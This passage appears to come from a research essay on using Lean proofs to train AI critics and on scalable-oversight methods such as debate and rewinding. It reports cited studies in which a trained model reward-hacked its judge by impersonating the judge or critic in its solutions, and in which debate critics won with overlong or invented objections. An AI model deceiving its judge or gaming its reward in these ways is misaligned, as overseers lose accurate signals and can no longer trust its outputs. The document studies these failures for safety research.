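The classification lists every finite simple group, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of it, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. The post treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right, but a proof rules out only some mistakes. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and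 unprovable. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable. Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

Even a faithful formal statement may not capture the question experts care about, and Lean can't check for that. In September 2026 OpenAI proved, with a Lean version, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. The proof applies a contrived outside force to the fluid. The official prize problem allows such a force, so the result settles the problem as worded. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had wanted to know what happens without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup without a force in November.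 Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists that month's results by how "digested" they are, starting with a related proof that people can read.

People also have to remember which text Lean accepted. OpenAI published a paper alongside its Navier–Stokes code, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5. That theorem is weaker and has a different proof, so it doesn't confirm the lemma, though the lemma may well be true.

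GPT-6 Astra was also given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorization. An overseer can rely on that result to know that the theorem is true, but still needs a critic to judge whether the written argument is sound.

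In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a more philosophical objection. He believes results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority, because a skeptic knows a result only after studying it. That seems right for someone who wants to understand the mathematics. But an overseer deciding whether to rely on a result mostly needs a reliable way to tell whether it is correct, and several programs that anyone can rerun are a much better authority than a company's word.

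### Can formal labels get ahead of human graders?

The case for training critics on formal labels rests partly on how fast autoformalization has improved. In September 2025, according to Hales, Math Inc.'s system still needed human help when it got stuck on the prime number theorem. By March 2026 it had autoformalized the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, and in May a group at Meta autoformalized large parts of 26 textbooks. As provers settle harder claims, they could label arguments that only a handful of people can grade, and eventually arguments that nobody can. A critic trained on those labels would not have to be limited by the ability of human graders.

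However, a prover that can handle hard theorems doesn't automatically produce labels for hard prose. The Riemann hypothesis proof came without a paper, so a critic of prose can't be trained on its 17 million lines of code alone. A model could write an explanation of the code, but someone would have to check that the explanation matches the code. Fermat's Last Theorem has a prose proof, but a correct proof supplies only positive labels, and critics also need hard arguments with naturally occurring errors.

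Ordinary research may be the best source of those. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a frontier model can verify their own papers in Lean. If they recorded each place where formalizing a proof forced them to correct the prose, they would collect real, research-level errors with known locations.

The labels would also have to stay accurate as the proofs got harder. Research mathematics uses more concepts that Mathlib lacks, so more sound steps will probably fail for purely formal reasons. If the disputed share of LeanPRM's "incorrect" labels rose from 43% to 80%, the learning signal J would drop from about 0.55 to 0.18, and four in five of the rejections the critic learned from would be wrong.

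In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show that when a learner sees only a judge's verdicts on debates, a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. For any constant d above 1, they construct a problem that a learner could master with d mistakes if the judge were always right. If the judge is wrong k times, every learner makes at least on the order of d · k mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 50, that is on the order of 500 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for every example, the total would be 50 plus a smaller term.

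This is a worst case, and it doesn't apply directly to LeanPRM's critics, which get a label for every step. If anything, it is a reason to train critics on Lean's labels instead of on a judge's reactions to their arguments.

The critic must also recognize errors in proofs that it could not write. No experiment has tested this with formal labels that human graders could not supply, because experts can grade LeanPRM's problems. Researchers could train a critic on contest proofs and then test it on research-paper claims that Lean has proved or refuted and that expert graders often misjudge.

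### Debate and interactive proofs

Researchers in scalable oversight have mostly studied methods that don't need a proof assistant. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful system it doesn't trust. With a good protocol, the checker almost always accepts a true claim from an honest system and almost never accepts a false claim from a dishonest one.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two powerful models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. For example, one model defends the flawed proof about squares, and the other replies that step 1 fails for 1 and −1. The judge only has to square two numbers, however long the rest of the proof is. In theory, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, meaning any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

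Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that this result assumes one of the debaters is truthful. An honest debater can also lose to an obfuscated argument, in which a liar makes the flaw very hard to find. Guan and colleagues remove the need for a truthful model by having the overseer save and restore the AI model's state. The overseer asks one question, rewinds the model, and asks another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question.

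In one experiment, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgments to check computations that used up to 67 million. But the method works only for results that stay the same when a small share of the underlying judgments change, and one bad step can invalidate a proof. If every step needed a human judgment, the checker would need about as many judgments as the proof has steps, so the method wouldn't reduce human work.

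*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human checkers who make mistakes. Each extra check makes it less likely that a false claim gets through, but more likely that a true one is rejected. Suppose a proof has 14 steps and one of them is wrong. A person who checks steps at random needs 41 checks to have a 95% chance of picking the wrong one. If the person is right 98% of the time, a sound proof passes all 41 checks only 44% of the time. Random checks work much better for a product of two matrices, where a standard test catches any error at least half the time, but for proofs, people need a critic that finds the weak step.

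All of these methods depend on how often the judge is wrong, and a proof assistant can help measure that. Researchers could show a judge disputes about claims already proved or refuted in Lean, withhold the result, and count how often the judge picks the correct side. They could repeat this as the debaters improve.

### Training a model to debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to track a judge in this way. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgment serves as the reward. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

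The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on contest-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was right and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times and each side scored its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In both versions, the team used the answer key only to measure the results.

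The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain in peak accuracy less important than staying near the peak. Without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training.

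Debate did not stop the players from exploiting the judge, though. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this happens by default unless something restricts the players, so they limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. They also cite a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections, and they suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the models.

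In one of their smaller experiments, they used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Lean's labels could likewise produce a critic that is usually right but can't convince a weaker overseer. In another small experiment, the critic did not learn alongside the solver, and the results were no better than without debate. A critic trained once on Lean's labels and then left unchanged might have the same problem, because the solver can keep looking for errors the critic misses.

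The study measured only final answers, so a solution could earn full credit with bad reasoning. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on proofs and use Lean to check whether the judge is right about each disputed step.

### Letting critics decide what counts as correct

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* considers what happens when people can no longer write hard enough test questions or check the answers. Besides its mistaken worry about AI-written formal proofs, it objects that many tasks are hard to formalize and that the specification can be wrong. The projects that Hales and Taylor describe show that formalizing mathematics has become much easier since the paper appeared in February 2026, but many tasks outside mathematics are still hard to formalize. The specification can still be wrong in any field, including mathematics.

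The paper instead counts an answer as correct if no critic can make a successful case against it. One model writes a question, which is kept only if that model's own answer survives criticism from every other model. A second model answers the question, and the first can then point to a specific error. A panel of other models votes on the objection, and if the panel isn't unanimous, people decide. In a test of eight models across 44 areas of mathematics, the panels settled all but 44 of about 620 objections. The resulting rankings largely agreed with scores on existing mathematics contests, and they barely changed when the much weaker GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators.

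This is encouraging because it suggests an overseer can judge a specific objection without being able to solve the problem. But an answer also survives if every critic overlooks the same mistake. To estimate how often wrong answers survived, the researchers checked whether surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. They found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall and at most 0.4% of pairs from leading models, and took this as a sign that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. It could also mean that leading models increasingly make the same mistakes, since identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. Proving or disproving a sample of the surviving answers in Lean would help distinguish these explanations.

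### Critics where no checker exists

Most of the work people will want to oversee is not mathematics. The hope is that a critic trained on tasks that have a checker will still be reliable on tasks that don't. Transfer to other tasks has been modest so far, and the measurements come from small models.

The main worry is that the critic shares blind spots with the system whose arguments it judges, because developers will often build both from the same base model. Suppose 20 of every 100 arguments contain a flaw, and the critic accepts all 80 sound ones. If it catches 90% of the flaws, two flawed arguments get through, or about 2% of those it accepts. Now suppose neither model can detect half of the flaws. The critic still catches 90% of the others, so 11 flawed arguments get through, or 12% of those it accepts. Its verdicts are still right 89% of the time, which might look good enough.

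Training would make this worse. If developers reward the generator for passing the critic, it will learn to avoid the errors the critic catches and keep the ones both models miss. In mathematics, Lean can sometimes expose those errors with a counterexample. In a field without a checker, the critic's approval would keep rising and nobody would notice the remaining errors.

High average accuracy on a new subject would therefore be weak evidence that a critic generalizes. More convincing tests would have several features:

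- The subject has a checker, but the critic never trained on its verdicts.
- The errors come naturally from the model that the critic is supposed to oversee, and include some that the critic's own base model accepts.
- The researchers train the generator against the critic for a long time and use the hidden checker to see whether accuracy holds up.

Even then, researchers could test critics only in subjects where a checker exists, and these tend to have unusually clear answers. They could widen the range by adding questions whose answers will be known later, such as by having a critic judge arguments about an experiment's result before anyone runs it. This would take many cases, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was good.

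### Programs

Software is the closest field in which to try this. A program has an exact meaning, a failed test shows that it is wrong, and a proof assistant can show that it meets a specification for every input. Lean is also a programming language, so people can run the same code they prove things about. Miranda notes that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for writing access rules. In Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura discusses extending such proofs to a whole software stack.

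Programmers also argue about code in prose. A reviewer might write that a function never returns a negative number, or that a change can't affect existing users. If the code has a formal model, a prover can settle many such claims, which would provide labels for training a critic on arguments that aren't purely mathematical. Researchers could also use those labels to test a critic trained only on mathematics.

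The specification takes the place of the theorem's statement and can go wrong in the same ways. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Missing requirements are much harder to notice in a large system, and some requirements, such as that other people can maintain the code, have no obvious formal version.

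### Values and policy

Miranda goes much further and sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and relationships could not have a formal description. Even if that is right, a formal description would not be enough to check whether claims about them are true. For example, someone could argue that a city should ban cars from its center because the ban would reduce accidents, and the city should do whatever reduces accidents. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, but not that either premise is true. The first needs evidence, and most people would reject the second once they thought about what the city would have to give up.

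A critic trained on formal labels might still help here by catching an invalid inference or a missing premise. But policy disputes are usually about whether the premises are true and how much each consideration should count. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in such areas, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* advises against extending its method to fields where errors have no checkable witness. People might also trust the critic too much. If it had an excellent record on proofs, a city council might take its approval of the argument for the car ban as support for the ban, when the critic had checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises.
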